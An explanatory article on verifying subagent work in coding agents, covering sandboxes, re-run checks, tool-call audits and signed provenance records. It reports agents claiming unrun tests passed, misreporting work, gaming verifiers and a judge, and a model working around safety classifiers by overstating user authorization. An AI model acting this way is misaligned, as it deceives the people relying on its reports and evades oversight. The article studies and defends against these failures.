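# Sandboxing and provenance checks on subagent results in coding agents, and the evidence that they catch failures

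## How coding agents delegate work, and how delegated work fails

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on a software project by calling tools. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step. The harness, which is the software around the model, executes those calls and logs them. Many harnesses also let one agent start others. The parent agent splits a task, starts subagents that each work on one part, and combines the results. Each subagent has its own context, which is the text the model has available when it produces its next step. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) lists the tools that three current products provide for starting subagents: `Agent` in Anthropic's Claude Code, `spawn_agent` in OpenAI's Codex and `spawn_subagent` in xAI's Grok Build.

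Delegating work to a subagent saves space in the parent agent's context, because the subagent can read dozens of files and return a paragraph. But the parent then depends on a work report, which is the subagent's own account of what it did and established, and that account can be wrong. Developers guard against this with sandboxes, repeated tests, audits of the tool log and records of where a result came from. There is much less evidence on how often these checks catch bad results than on how often results are bad.

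### One delegation, step by step

Claude Code is a useful example because its documentation covers the whole cycle of delegation. The parent agent first writes a brief for the subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the subagent doesn't receive the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. It starts with the brief, its own standing instructions, a few facts such as the working directory, the project's `CLAUDE.md` files (instructions that a team keeps beside its code) and a snapshot of the state of Git, the version-control system. Explore and Plan, two built-in subagents for searching and planning, start without the `CLAUDE.md` files and the Git snapshot. A restriction that the user mentioned earlier therefore reaches the subagent only if the parent copies it into the brief or it is already in a `CLAUDE.md` file that the subagent receives. Anthropic advises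 users to restate any rule that must reach the subagent, such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory".

The subagent then works, usually in the background, in the same directory as the parent. If the user asks for more separation, Claude Code creates a Git worktree, a second copy of the project in its own folder. By default, the worktree starts from the repository's default branch (a branch is one line of development, and the default one is often called `main`) rather than from the commit the parent has open. A parent halfway through a feature can therefore hand a fix to a subagent whose copy of the code lacks that feature. The subagent's Git snapshot includes the branch name, but the subagent isn't required to report it.

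When the subagent stops, its final message goes back to the parent, but according to Anthropic's developer guide, "intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent". In the simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the parent sends a brief of 120 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files, and the parent gets back 420 tokens plus a small trailer. The trailer contains token counts and the duration, which don't help in judging whether the work was sound.

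More detail can be lost when the parent agent passes a subagent's result on to the user. Anthropic warns developers that the parent "may summarize it in its own response", and the result may already be a summary. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a repair to an audio player. A delegated assessment suggested that one component *might* not be receiving sound. The final report to the user stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although no observation had isolated it as the cause. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation, so this can happen several times before a result reaches the user. Forks, which are subagents that inherit the parent's whole conversation, solve the problem of briefs that leave out needed context, but they also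 send back only a final result.

The harness adds some information to what the subagent returns. If a subagent hits its turn limit, Claude Code marks the output as partial, and if a service error cuts the subagent off, the parent is notified. Claude Code also scans each report for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, and adds a header stating that instructions inside carry no authority from the user. In auto mode, a classifier that vets tool calls also reviews the subagent's work and report before delivery. The labels and the scan address interrupted runs and injected instructions, but they do not verify claims such as "all tests pass".

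A record of what a subagent did usually still exists. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file and keeps it for 30 days by default. The transcript includes the tool-call record (the commands, file reads and edits, with their output). The parent can also resume most subagents, with their full history, and question them, but someone has to decide to check. Smyth and colleagues compared agents' final responses with their logs and found that the products store subagent activity in different ways. They had to gather the subagents' records separately before they could count which files an agent had read. They also quote Anthropic's admission that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

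### An invented example

Suppose a company's application has lost several database indexes, the lookup structures that let a database find rows without scanning a whole table. A parent agent, working on a branch called `release`, asks a subagent to restore the missing indexes, run the tests, and report back. The project has 225 tests.

The subagent gets a worktree that starts from `main`. It adds the indexes there and runs the 2 tests with "index" in their names, which both pass. It then reports, "Done, all tests pass."

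The parent has only those four words to judge by. The tool-call record, which is in another file, contains the branch name, a test command that selected two tests, and the output "2 passed". The report is partly correct, since the subagent did write the indexes and every test it ran passed. But 223 tests never ran, and `release` still has no indexes. If the parent accepts the report, it will tell the user the release is ready. Probably nothing will break that day, because a missing index tends to make queries slow rather than wrong, and the first symptom may be a slow page in production a week later.

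### Kinds of delegated failure

A delegated failure is a fault in a subagent's work or report that the parent agent passes on if it accepts the report. This section separates five kinds because they leave different traces. Most of the real cases below come from Yang and colleagues, who started from conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded the point. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven subtypes. Few of the published cases mention a subagent, but they apply reasonably well to delegation because a developer reading an agent's closing report is in much the same position as a parent agent reading a subagent's.

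The simplest kind is *work not done but reported done*. Smyth and colleagues call this overclaiming and define it as a final response that reports work the agent's transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition does not depend on the agent's intent, and it applies even when the finished product is correct. In one of Yang's cases, an agent listed a chart button among "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip. It had written the tooltip and imported it into the right file but never attached it to the button.

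Delegated work can also be *wrong but pass the subagent's own tests*. One agent had to ensure that newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables all ended up with the same indexes. Two tests comparing indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But when a table's key already consisted of several columns, the agent's code exited before the step that created the indexes, and neither test covered such a table with its indexes missing. Another agent rebuilt a plugin that passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, but hung when the user tried it with the real program. The tests in both cases were genuine but did not cover the conditions under which the code failed. A subagent that writes its own tests can easily build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

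*Real work on the wrong branch, file or version* is harder to spot because much of the evidence is genuine. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." The pull request (a proposal to merge a branch, which reviewers discuss and approve) tracked a branch in a contributor's copy of the repository, but the agent had pushed to a different branch in the main repository. Another agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A third declared production "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older commit. Any of these agents could have given its parent an authentic log of a successful operation if asked for proof.

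In *invented tool output*, an agent reports a test run, measurement or error message that no tool returned. Yang and colleagues have no subtype for this, but they cite a review of agent incidents by Hasan and Biswas that includes fabricated evidence as a category. Misreading real output is a different failure. In one of Yang's cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output so that only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied" remained, then reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. A search for missing log entries would have found nothing, because the line was real but didn't support the agent's conclusion.

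Finally, a subagent may take *actions outside the task*, such as deleting files it had no reason to touch or using a credential it came across. Honest reporting doesn't prevent this, because the report comes after the damage is done. In its assessment of its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (scripts that decide whether a command may run), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The same assessment scores ignoring explicit constraints, hallucinating inputs and falsely claiming completed tasks as separate behaviours, which is fairly close to the division used here.

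In the index example, the subagent failed in two of these ways. It did real work on the wrong branch, and it reported a full test run that never happened.

The list leaves out one case, in which every subagent's work is sound and every report is accurate but the combined result is wrong. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) describes a bookmark manager that a parent splits into three briefs. One subagent builds the database layer, another writes the rules for valid input, and both leave a report file. The subagent that builds the web server reads those two files before it starts. Osmani warns that with careless scoping two agents could write to the same file. Mismatched assumptions can do similar damage even when each agent writes to its own files. If the database subagent stores dates in universal time and the input subagent checks them against local time, each piece can pass its own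 tests, but the assembled program will mishandle entries made around midnight. Comparing each report with its log won't reveal the fault, because the reports are accurate, so somebody has to test the assembled program.

### Checks, and what counts as a catch

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) proposes that in such systems a worker's own report can move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and that completing the work requires evidence someone else has observed. Jarmak reports that in a set of 1,750 runs over 50 tasks and four models, one model submitted work in every trial but resolved only 44% of them under an external test.

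Four checks can supply such evidence or limit the damage without it:

- A sandbox limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach.
- In a re-run check, someone other than the reporting agent runs a test, build or query again on the delivered work.
- A tool-call audit compares an agent's claims or actions with its tool-call record.
- A provenance tag is data attached to a result that identifies the agent, command, input and code version behind it.

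Two numbers describe how well a check finds failures. Recall is the share of real failures that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real failures. Take 100 subagent results, of which 20 contain a failure, and a check that raises 15 alarms:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound result | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The check caught 12 of the 20 failures, so its recall is 60%, and 12 of the 15 results it flagged were failures, so its precision is 80%. A check that flagged all 100 results would have perfect recall but only 20% precision, and it would be useless. Precision also depends on how common failures are. Suppose the same check, with the same false alarm rate, runs on 1,000 results that again include 20 failures. It still catches 12, but it now raises about 37 false alarms among the 980 sound results, and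 precision falls to roughly 24%. Precision measured on a benchmark full of failures can therefore overstate how precise a check will be when most of the results it checks are sound. Recall is harder to measure than precision because somebody has to find the failures that the check missed.

Neither number covers everything a developer wants from a check, because preventing harm, detecting a failure and repairing it are different tasks. In the index example, a sandbox might keep the subagent away from the production database, but the release would still go out without its indexes. Someone could detect the failure by noticing `main` or "2 passed" in the record. Repairing it would mean getting the indexes onto `release` and running all 225 tests there, which may reveal new problems.

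In the real pull-request case, detecting the failure did not immediately lead to a repair. The user noticed that the pull request still had conflicts and questioned the agent's "Done." The agent inspected the branch settings and pushed again under the name it expected, but the pull request did not change. It pushed the finished work to the right place only after working out that the branch belonged to the contributor's copy of the repository.

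## What sandboxes and re-run checks can show

Sandboxes and re-run checks don't rely on anything the subagent reports. They produce different evidence because a sandbox acts while the subagent is working and a re-run check comes afterwards. Only the re-run check directly tests a claim such as "all tests pass".

### What a sandbox enforces

Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to block operations outside a permitted set of files and network addresses. Anthropic's documentation page *Sandboxing* gives the default limits. Commands can write only to the folder they start in and its subfolders, but they can read almost everything on the computer, apart from certain denied folders. Network requests pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards only requests to approved domains. The same limits apply to every program a command starts, which matters for coding agents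 because one test command can launch dozens of programs that don't appear as separate tool calls.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires the sandbox to block network connections to arbitrary sites, file writes outside the workspace, and all writes to the agent's configuration files, which can shape its behaviour in later sessions. It also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, which is stricter than Claude Code's default.

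Credentials need separate treatment because an agent with a valid password can do damage through ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the cloud version of Claude Code keeps the user's Git credentials outside the sandbox. The Git program inside holds only a limited credential. A proxy checks that credential and confirms that any push goes to the configured branch before attaching the real access token. The branch rule is a security measure, but it would also stop some of the wrong-branch pushes described earlier if someone had configured the right branch.

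Sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they cover. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and some extensions still run directly on the user's machine, under separate permission rules. A container, which gives software its own file system, covers the whole agent, as does a virtual machine, which also provides a separate operating system.

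Git worktrees separate subagents much less. Jarmak notes that each worktree has its own working files, but all share the repository's branch references and metadata. Two subagents in separate worktrees won't overwrite each other's working files, but either can move a branch that the other depends on. In Jarmak's own system, a controller once gave several agents in separate worktrees the wrong starting commit. An automatic guard blocked one commit, but other work had already begun.

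A parent agent and its subagent may also share one sandbox. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes the collection of 908 tasks in which a parent agent could delegate work. The parent and subagent had separate sessions, but their tool calls ran in the same environment. This setup protects everything outside the sandbox from both agents, but leaves the parent's files exposed to the subagent.

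### The evidence a sandbox leaves

A sandbox can leave a record of blocked actions. Claude Code notifies the user when a command tries to access something outside the sandbox, and Anthropic advises developers to review these attempts. A blocked request to an unfamiliar server is a good reason to check what the subagent was doing, but it doesn't prove misconduct, because many ordinary development tools contact servers that nobody has approved yet. An empty log is even weaker evidence of good conduct, because it omits everything the subagent did within its permissions.

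A sandbox can also make it easy to compare the files before and after the work. For another part of its training data, the K2 Team ran each agent in a sandbox with a disposable copy-on-write layer, which held the agent's changes and left the original files untouched. When the agent finished, the system saved only its task folder. With a known starting state, a developer can list, without asking the subagent, every file it added, changed or deleted.

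That list is enough to show that some reports are false. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's story of an agent that resumed an interrupted task and found a nearly completed checklist and a worktree with no unsaved changes. The earlier attempt had changed nothing. The resuming agent also changed nothing, but it ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete. Comparing the starting and ending commits would have shown that nothing had changed.

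A list of changed files can't show that the changes are correct, or that a test run happened as described. A subagent can stay within every sandbox limit and still return a false report. NVIDIA's guidance excludes risks from inaccurate output, which the company treats as "user-level responsibilities".

In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A permission prompt asks the user whether a command may run, so the figure measures how much less often users were interrupted. The post does not report how many failures the sandbox caught. Removing those prompts may reduce oversight only slightly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew.

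Isolation can also hide evidence. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, blocked the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A team that isolates its subagents more tightly therefore needs a way to get records out of the sandbox.

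### A re-run check, step by step

Much of the careful work on re-running tests comes from people who build benchmarks and training tasks, because a score means little if the agent could influence its own grading. Their rules, combined with Jarmak's, give a procedure that also suits a subagent's work:

1. Fix the commit. The checker records the exact commit that the subagent delivered and the one it started from. Jarmak's rule is that a pass for one version never carries over to another, however small the difference. The starting point needs care as well. When the K2 Team built tasks from pull requests, the recorded base commit differed in about 15% of cases from the merge base, which is the common ancestor of the two branches. A comparison from the wrong base can attribute other people's changes to the subagent.

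2. Check it out cleanly. The commit goes into a new container without the subagent's leftover files, installed packages or settings. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, a benchmark in which agents build whole repositories, copy each finished project into a fresh container with networking switched off. Rebuilding the right environment can be difficult. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, found that neither a package list nor the final test command captures everything an agent did to get old software running. Their system extracts the setup steps from the execution record and replays them in a new container, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account or its temporary session.

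3. Use tests that the subagent could not edit. *Zero2Repo* adds its tests only after the agent has submitted its work. A company project rarely has hidden tests, but the checker can take the test files from the starting commit or a protected branch. Jarmak's own review pipeline reads its rules from the base branch and fails if they are missing there, since an empty set of rules would approve everything. Tests that the subagent wrote are still worth running, but they are part of the work under review.

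4. Run them outside the subagent's session. The harness or an automatic build service starts the command. The verifier instructions in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) require it to use the command, web address or screen that a real user would use, and forbid it to change the delivered work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) recommends running any check that alters data on a copy where possible, then inspecting the final product again. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, starts a new container for each test file to reduce interference between tests.

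5. Read the exit status and the number of tests executed. The exit status is a number that a program returns when it ends, and by convention zero means success. Some test tools also return zero when every test was skipped. *RepoClean* therefore counts a file as passing only if at least one test passes and none fails or hits an error. Comparing the count with the expected total is stricter still. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) gives an example in which 1,426 tests passed, 15 were skipped and 4 ended in errors. The agent replied, "All tests passed successfully."

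6. Query the system that owns the state. Jarmak argues that the evidence for a claim should come from whichever system holds the fact in question. For a database migration, which is a scripted change to a database's structure, the checker should look at the migration file, the resulting structure and a test against an isolated database. For a cloud setting, it should read the value back from the cloud provider. Having a second agent paraphrase the first agent's report provides no independent evidence.

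A check can itself go wrong, for example if the machine runs out of time or the test command starts in an outdated copy of the project. Jarmak marks such a run "indeterminate" and repeats the check, because the run showed nothing about the work. This requires recording the version of the work, the version of the check and the environment in which the check ran.

The full procedure can also take too long. Jarmak writes for large organizations whose test suites may be too slow to run in full on every change. Such a team can re-run a selection, but it should report which tests it ran and how many. Otherwise it will repeat the subagent's mistake of presenting part of a test suite as the whole.

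### Testing the check itself

A check that passes everything seems sound until someone runs it on work known to be broken. The K2 Team's rules for its training tasks are designed to expose such checks. Each task includes a verifier, a script that checks whether an agent has succeeded. The verifier must fail on the original code and pass once the known correct change is applied, a condition the team calls "fail-to-pass".

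This condition alone was too weak, because the agent that prepared the environment also wrote the verifier. A script can detect whether the correct change has been applied without running a test, for instance by searching the files for text from that change. The synthesis agent often took such shortcuts in the early runs. The team added automatic searches for known shortcuts, including scripts that discarded the test command's exit status, but agents got around these too. A language model now reads the script and its execution log. It checks that the script calls a recognized test runner, that the result comes from real assertions (statements in a test that must hold for it to pass), and that the results differ depending on whether the correct change has been applied.

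Roughly 64,000 environments passed validation, and the team rated 38,000 of them high quality. These totals count only what the pipeline accepted, so they can't be used to tell how many bad verifiers it missed. They also cover training tasks rather than delegated work inside a company, but the danger of a bad verifier is the same whenever a subagent writes both the code and the test for it.

Even a real test can fail on faulty code and pass on the corrected code for reasons unrelated to the fault. Shi and colleagues examined a change to Checkmk, a monitoring program, in which a developer replaced the value for "no information" with an empty list. The program then reported some network links as down when it should have consulted their traffic counters. One of five tests failed on the faulty version and all five passed on the corrected one, so only that one test was evidence of the fault. A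 missing package or a test that doesn't suit the older version could have produced the same pattern. Their system therefore uses a language model to check whether the code change explains the failure, and it excludes unresolved cases.

Yang, Shi and colleagues also test their suites against deliberately bad programs. A correct reference program must pass every test, and programs with planted defects or forbidden shortcuts must get no credit. They revised each task until a round of checking found no defects, which took at most four rounds. A software team can do something similar by deleting a line that a test is meant to check and confirming that the test fails.

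A faulty check can also reject good work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) studied tests written by independent verifier agents. After the experiment, the researchers discovered that their harness called every test function without arguments, so tests designed to run on several inputs failed on every program, including the correct reference. The defect affected 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. The reference program had revealed a problem, but the fault was in the harness, not the tests. The raw release check had counted these tests as failures.

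Sandboxes need testing for the same reasons. Jarmak recommends trying a forbidden write to confirm that the system refuses it, then trying the permitted operation to confirm that it works. The forbidden write is an important test for Claude Code because, by default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can change a setting so that it stops instead. Without that change, an empty list of blocked actions may only mean that the sandbox wasn't running.

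### Both checks on the missing indexes

In the database example, the subagent added the indexes to a copy of `main` instead of `release`, ran 2 of the 225 tests and reported that all tests passed. Suppose it worked in a sandbox that allowed writes to its worktree and blocked the production database. It never tried to reach anything outside the worktree, so the list of blocked actions is empty. The file comparison shows the new indexes, which seems to support the report. Only someone who compares the worktree's starting commit with `release` will notice the wrong branch. A rule restricting pushes to `release` wouldn't have helped, because the subagent never pushed.

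A re-run check runs all 225 tests on the latest commit to `release`. If either of the two index tests checks the database's structure, it fails, and the failure alerts the parent to the missing work. But if the tests check only query results, all 225 may pass, since a missing index rarely changes those results. The subagent's statement would then happen to be true of `release`, even though the indexes are missing.

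The checker builds an empty database from the migration files on `release` and queries `pg_indexes`, a view that lists indexes in the PostgreSQL database system. The required indexes aren't in the list, so the migration files on `release` don't create them. The same query on a database built from the subagent's worktree should list them, which would confirm that the check finds the indexes when they exist. After deployment, someone has to query the production database too, because a correct migration file doesn't prove that anyone ran it there.

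### What both checks miss

Neither a sandbox nor a re-run check detects a fault in behaviour that no test covers, unless the fault crosses the sandbox's boundary. In *Zero2Repo*, 95 of the 121 submissions that failed the hidden tests still passed at least 90% of them. A less thorough test suite could have accepted many of these programs, and the projects that subagents work on often have less thorough suites.

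Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, make a re-run check less reliable because it can reject correct work or accept broken work. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers re-ran only 3.2% of builds on the same commit, but 67.73% of those builds changed their result. Developers mostly re-run builds they already distrust, so the second figure doesn't measure flakiness across all builds. It does show why one failed run is a poor reason to discard a subagent's work.

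Repeating a test until it passes makes a faulty change more likely to be accepted. If the change has a 10% chance of passing a flaky test on each run, and the runs are independent, it has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once in five runs. Jarmak allows retries when the infrastructure is at fault but gives each one a new identifier, so that the record shows how many attempts a pass required.

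Even a perfect re-run won't catch *wrong requirements*. Suppose the parent's list of missing indexes omits one that a busy page depends on. The subagent restores every index on the list, and the check passes because it compares the database with the same list, but the page stays slow. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* warns its verifier about repeating the agent's own error, but that warning can't supply a missing requirement. To find the omission, someone has to compare the list with what the users need.

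*Effects outside the repository* don't show up when tests are re-run in a fresh container. The container makes the test result trustworthy by discarding whatever the subagent did elsewhere, which may include damage. If the subagent sent an email or deleted a record in an external service it was allowed to use, the sandbox would not have blocked the action and the re-run would not reveal it. Jarmak cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that introduced risks into 328 office and coding-style workspace tasks. In 66.22% of 6,560 runs, the agent completed the task but also triggered a predefined sign of unsafe behaviour, so a check of the finished task alone would have accepted those runs.

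A pass for the combined project doesn't show that every subagent's report was true. The K2 Team labelled 2,133 subagent sessions by whether the parent agent's final result passed, which it did for 1,349, and states that these labels are not independent judgements of the subagents. The parent may have corrected a subagent's mistake or ignored its report. Identifying which subagent made a false claim requires comparing each subagent's report with the record of its work.

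## How audits and provenance records tie a claim to its evidence

A re-run check shows how the delivered code behaves now, but it takes a tool-call audit to show whether a subagent ran the tests it reported, and on which copy of the project. A provenance tag makes the audit easier by keeping the evidence beside the result, so nobody has to search a long transcript for it.

### The audit, step by step

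The auditor, which may be a person, a script or another model, first splits the report into checkable claims. Even "Done, all tests pass" contains two, one about the work and one about the tests. The reports that Yang and colleagues used to test their auditor averaged nearly six claims that the records could settle. It helps to fix the list of claims before judging any of them. The audit instructions in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, supply a finished list and forbid the auditor to merge, delete or rewrite claims. Each claim must appear exactly once in the result, so the auditor can't quietly drop the ones that are hard to check.

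Next, the auditor finds the tool calls that bear on each claim. It uses only records from before the report to judge whether the subagent had grounds for the claim. Yang and colleagues withheld everything later from their auditor, including the user's objections and the agent's admissions. A later test can still help establish whether the claim was true, if nothing relevant changed in between. If the subagent started subagents of its own, the auditor also needs their transcripts before it can conclude that a command never ran.

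After finding a command related to a claim, the auditor still has to check that the evidence concerns the same object, conditions and version as the claim.

When two parts of a program look alike, it is easy to miss that an agent edited one and made a claim about the other. In one of Yang's cases, a user wanted an error message to appear directly on a card. The agent edited a similar list on the settings page and reported that the card would now show the message. The log contained an edit with the right wording, but to the wrong component.

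In another of their cases, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user that searching again would show all the serious findings. But the interface still requested 100 results with every search, so the new default never applied. An auditor who checked only that the edit had been made, and not whether the new default applied, would have accepted the claim.

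*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of how coding agents act on evidence, counts an agent's statement that it has verified its work as supported only if the agent ran a relevant check on the delivered files after its final change to the source. An unfounded statement remains unsupported even if the patch later passes the official tests. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other agents, illustrates why the check must come after the final change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required reports in both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run.

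The auditor can now label the claim *supported* if the evidence covers all of it, *contradicted* if applicable evidence conflicts with it, or *unresolved* if the records don't settle it. When the records are complete but the agent asserted more than they establish, Yang and colleagues call this a support gap and count it as unfaithful reporting. When a necessary record is missing, they leave the claim unresolved, as they did with 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected. A parent agent can respond to a support gap by asking for the missing check or a narrower claim. If the record itself is missing, a re-run is better, because questioning the subagent only produces another claim.

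A complete log can also leave a claim unresolved. The reviewers in *Knowing When to Stop* reached a decision on 250 of 252 runs. The other two came from one task on Sphinx, a documentation tool, in which a link check ended with an error. An error can be correct when the link is deliberately broken, but the output didn't show whether the program had handled the local path as intended.

*AgenticFinBench* judges separately whether the agent's trace supports each claim and whether the claim is true. A subagent that correctly guesses that the tests pass, for example, has made a true claim without support. The parent agent can still ship the code if someone else confirms the result, but it has reason to trust that subagent's next report less.

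### Rules and model judges

Parts of an audit need no judgement. A script can check whether the agent opened a file before describing it, whether a named command ran, how many tests it executed, and whether the last test run came after the last edit. The script gives the same answer every time, however confidently the report is worded. But someone has to choose a rule that tests the claim, which is harder than it looks.

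Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, applied fixed rules to 10 announcements of code fixes by a coordinating agent on a platform they help to run. Their main rule looked for the promised safeguard in the file the agent had named, and 4 of the 10 claims failed. Only two of those failures indicate a wrong location. In both, the safeguard was in another file, and Lei and Lei couldn't tell whether the agent had edited the wrong file or misnamed the right one. In the third, the safeguard was in a file with the right name, but in a folder that the search didn't cover. In the fourth, the text was present, and Lei and Lei couldn't reproduce their own verdict.

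Another rule in the study required the file's modification time to be no earlier than the announcement. Three claims failed this rule, but a true claim would also fail if the agent finished the fix before announcing it. A false claim would pass if the file later received an unrelated edit. The study is better evidence that poorly designed rules give wrong results than that 40% of the agent's claims were false.

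A model acting as judge can compare meanings. One report in Yang's sample described a list with "infinite scroll", although the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. A script searching for the word "scroll" could easily miss this error. Yang's detector, a model guided by a list of common reporting errors, caught it, but the same model missed it when simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the same records without that guidance.

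Judges also make mistakes that rules don't. Yang's detector found about 87% of the unfaithful claims that human annotators had marked, but it sometimes required more evidence than they did. When an agent claimed that an installation had created a particular file, the detector objected because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because that tool normally creates the file, which had been absent before. Persuasive text can also mislead a judge. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated tool output learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge but not its accuracy.

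It makes sense to use scripts to check what they can and give the judge the rest, along with the relevant tool output rather than the subagent's commentary. *AgenticFinBench* requires its auditor to keep quotations that a person can review. A script can then confirm that each quotation appears in a tool's output. This catches evidence that the judge invented, but it doesn't prove that the judge interpreted the quotation correctly.

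Some claims need a re-run as well as an audit. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, a system that audits research papers written by agents. It compares each paper's claims with the code, then runs the code where a claim depends on a measured result. Its four outcomes are matched, mismatched, blocked and not reproduced. Blocked runs correspond to the "indeterminate" re-runs described earlier.

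### What belongs in a provenance tag

The audit is much simpler if every result comes with the facts needed to match its claims to the evidence. Several of the fields below are hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, any change to the file produces a different string, so two parties can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file.

| Field | Contents | Error it can expose |
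|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent and session made the call | Credit for another agent's work |
| Command | The full text, options and working folder | A partial test run reported as complete |
| Input hashes | The files the command used | An altered test or an outdated data file |
| Output hashes | The files and log it produced | Changes made after the run |
| Commit | The code version, plus any unsaved changes | Work on the wrong branch |
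| Time | Start and finish | Tests run before the final edit |
| Exit status | The number the program returned | A failed command reported as a success |

The fields in a provenance tag are most useful together. A commit doesn't identify the tested code if the agent had uncommitted edits, so the tag also needs a hash of the working files. An exit status can mislead without the full command. For example, `pytest | tail -1` runs a project's tests and prints the last line of output, but a standard Unix shell by default returns the exit status of `tail`, which is zero even when tests fail.

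A log of completed actions also doesn't establish the final state. *AgentSWE* notes that an entry in its effect log can read "completed" although the workspace never reached the state the agent described. Jarmak describes the opposite case, in which an outside service acts on a request but the system that sent it never saves the result. An auditor who finds no result in the log therefore can't infer that nothing happened.

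The harness has to write the provenance tag, because a subagent that types "exit status 0" into its report has only made another claim that somebody must check. The harness can create a record of the result by running the command itself and storing the exit status the operating system returns. A subagent that can edit the stored file can falsify that record, so the harness should keep its records outside every folder the subagent can write to.

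The harness records only what passes through it. If a subagent writes a script that runs twelve programs, the log may contain only one command. The script could print "225 passed" without running a test, and the harness would store that line. Input hashes help because they let the auditor recover the exact script and read it.

Jarmak recommends keeping an append-only source record and a separate store of summaries derived from it. Each summary item carries its provenance and the version of the program that extracted it. If a system overwrites the original log with a summary, a later auditor can't recover what the summary left out. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so a tag that only points to a transcript eventually loses its evidence. Either the tag should contain the key facts or the log it refers to should be kept.

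### What a signature adds

A digital signature protects a tag once it leaves the harness. The signer computes the signature from the tag with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the text hasn't changed since someone with access to the private key signed it, but not that the text is true.

Software companies already use signed records of this kind, called attestations, to protect the path from source code to finished program. The open framework in-toto defines a common format for them. An in-toto attestation identifies files by their hashes and contains a typed statement about them, such as how they were built. In the original in-toto design, the record for each step lists the command, the input and output files, and by-products such as printed output and the return value. These fields cover most of the tag above. The project's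 owner also signs a layout, a plan that lists the required steps and who may perform each one. A checker can then detect a missing step or a file that changed between steps.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a provenance record should contain for a software build and grades how far a recipient can rely on it. At build level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. Level 3 requires stronger isolation, including keeping the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. The same principle applies to subagents, which can't forge the harness's record if only the harness can use the key. If the key is inside the subagent's sandbox, a valid signature shows only that something in that sandbox signed the statement.

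Neither SLSA nor in-toto certifies that the code works. SLSA provenance can show that a build service produced a program from a certain commit, but the program may still have serious bugs. In-toto can carry signed test results, but the signature doesn't make the tests thorough. An attestation is most useful against wrong-branch and wrong-version failures, because it ties a result to hashes that a recipient can compare. It does very little to catch faulty work when the tests are weak.

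### When a checker vouches for another checker

In long delegation chains, the checks themselves need to be verified. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework in which agent A delegates to B, and B hands part of the task to C. B checks C's work, then delivers its own work to A with the full chain of attestations. A checks B's work directly and uses a signed attestation to check B's verification of C, without inspecting C's work itself.

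The arrangement suits a market of agents from different companies, where A may have no contract with C and B may not want to reveal its supplier. But it depends on several assumptions that a signature can't guarantee.

A must still trust that B really checked C's work. In one example from the paper, B's signed summary of C's work gives a completion status, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A can confirm that B signed it, but not how B arrived at 0.87. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify B's monitoring process. That would give A some reassurance about B's usual practice, but it wouldn't show that B followed the process this time.

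It also matters whether B signs a report about C, as in one passage, or C signs an attestation that A examines, as in another. The signature establishes that B made a statement about C in the first case, and that C made a statement about its own work in the second. Either statement supports the claim only if it comes with evidence that A can inspect, such as the test command, the commit and the output.

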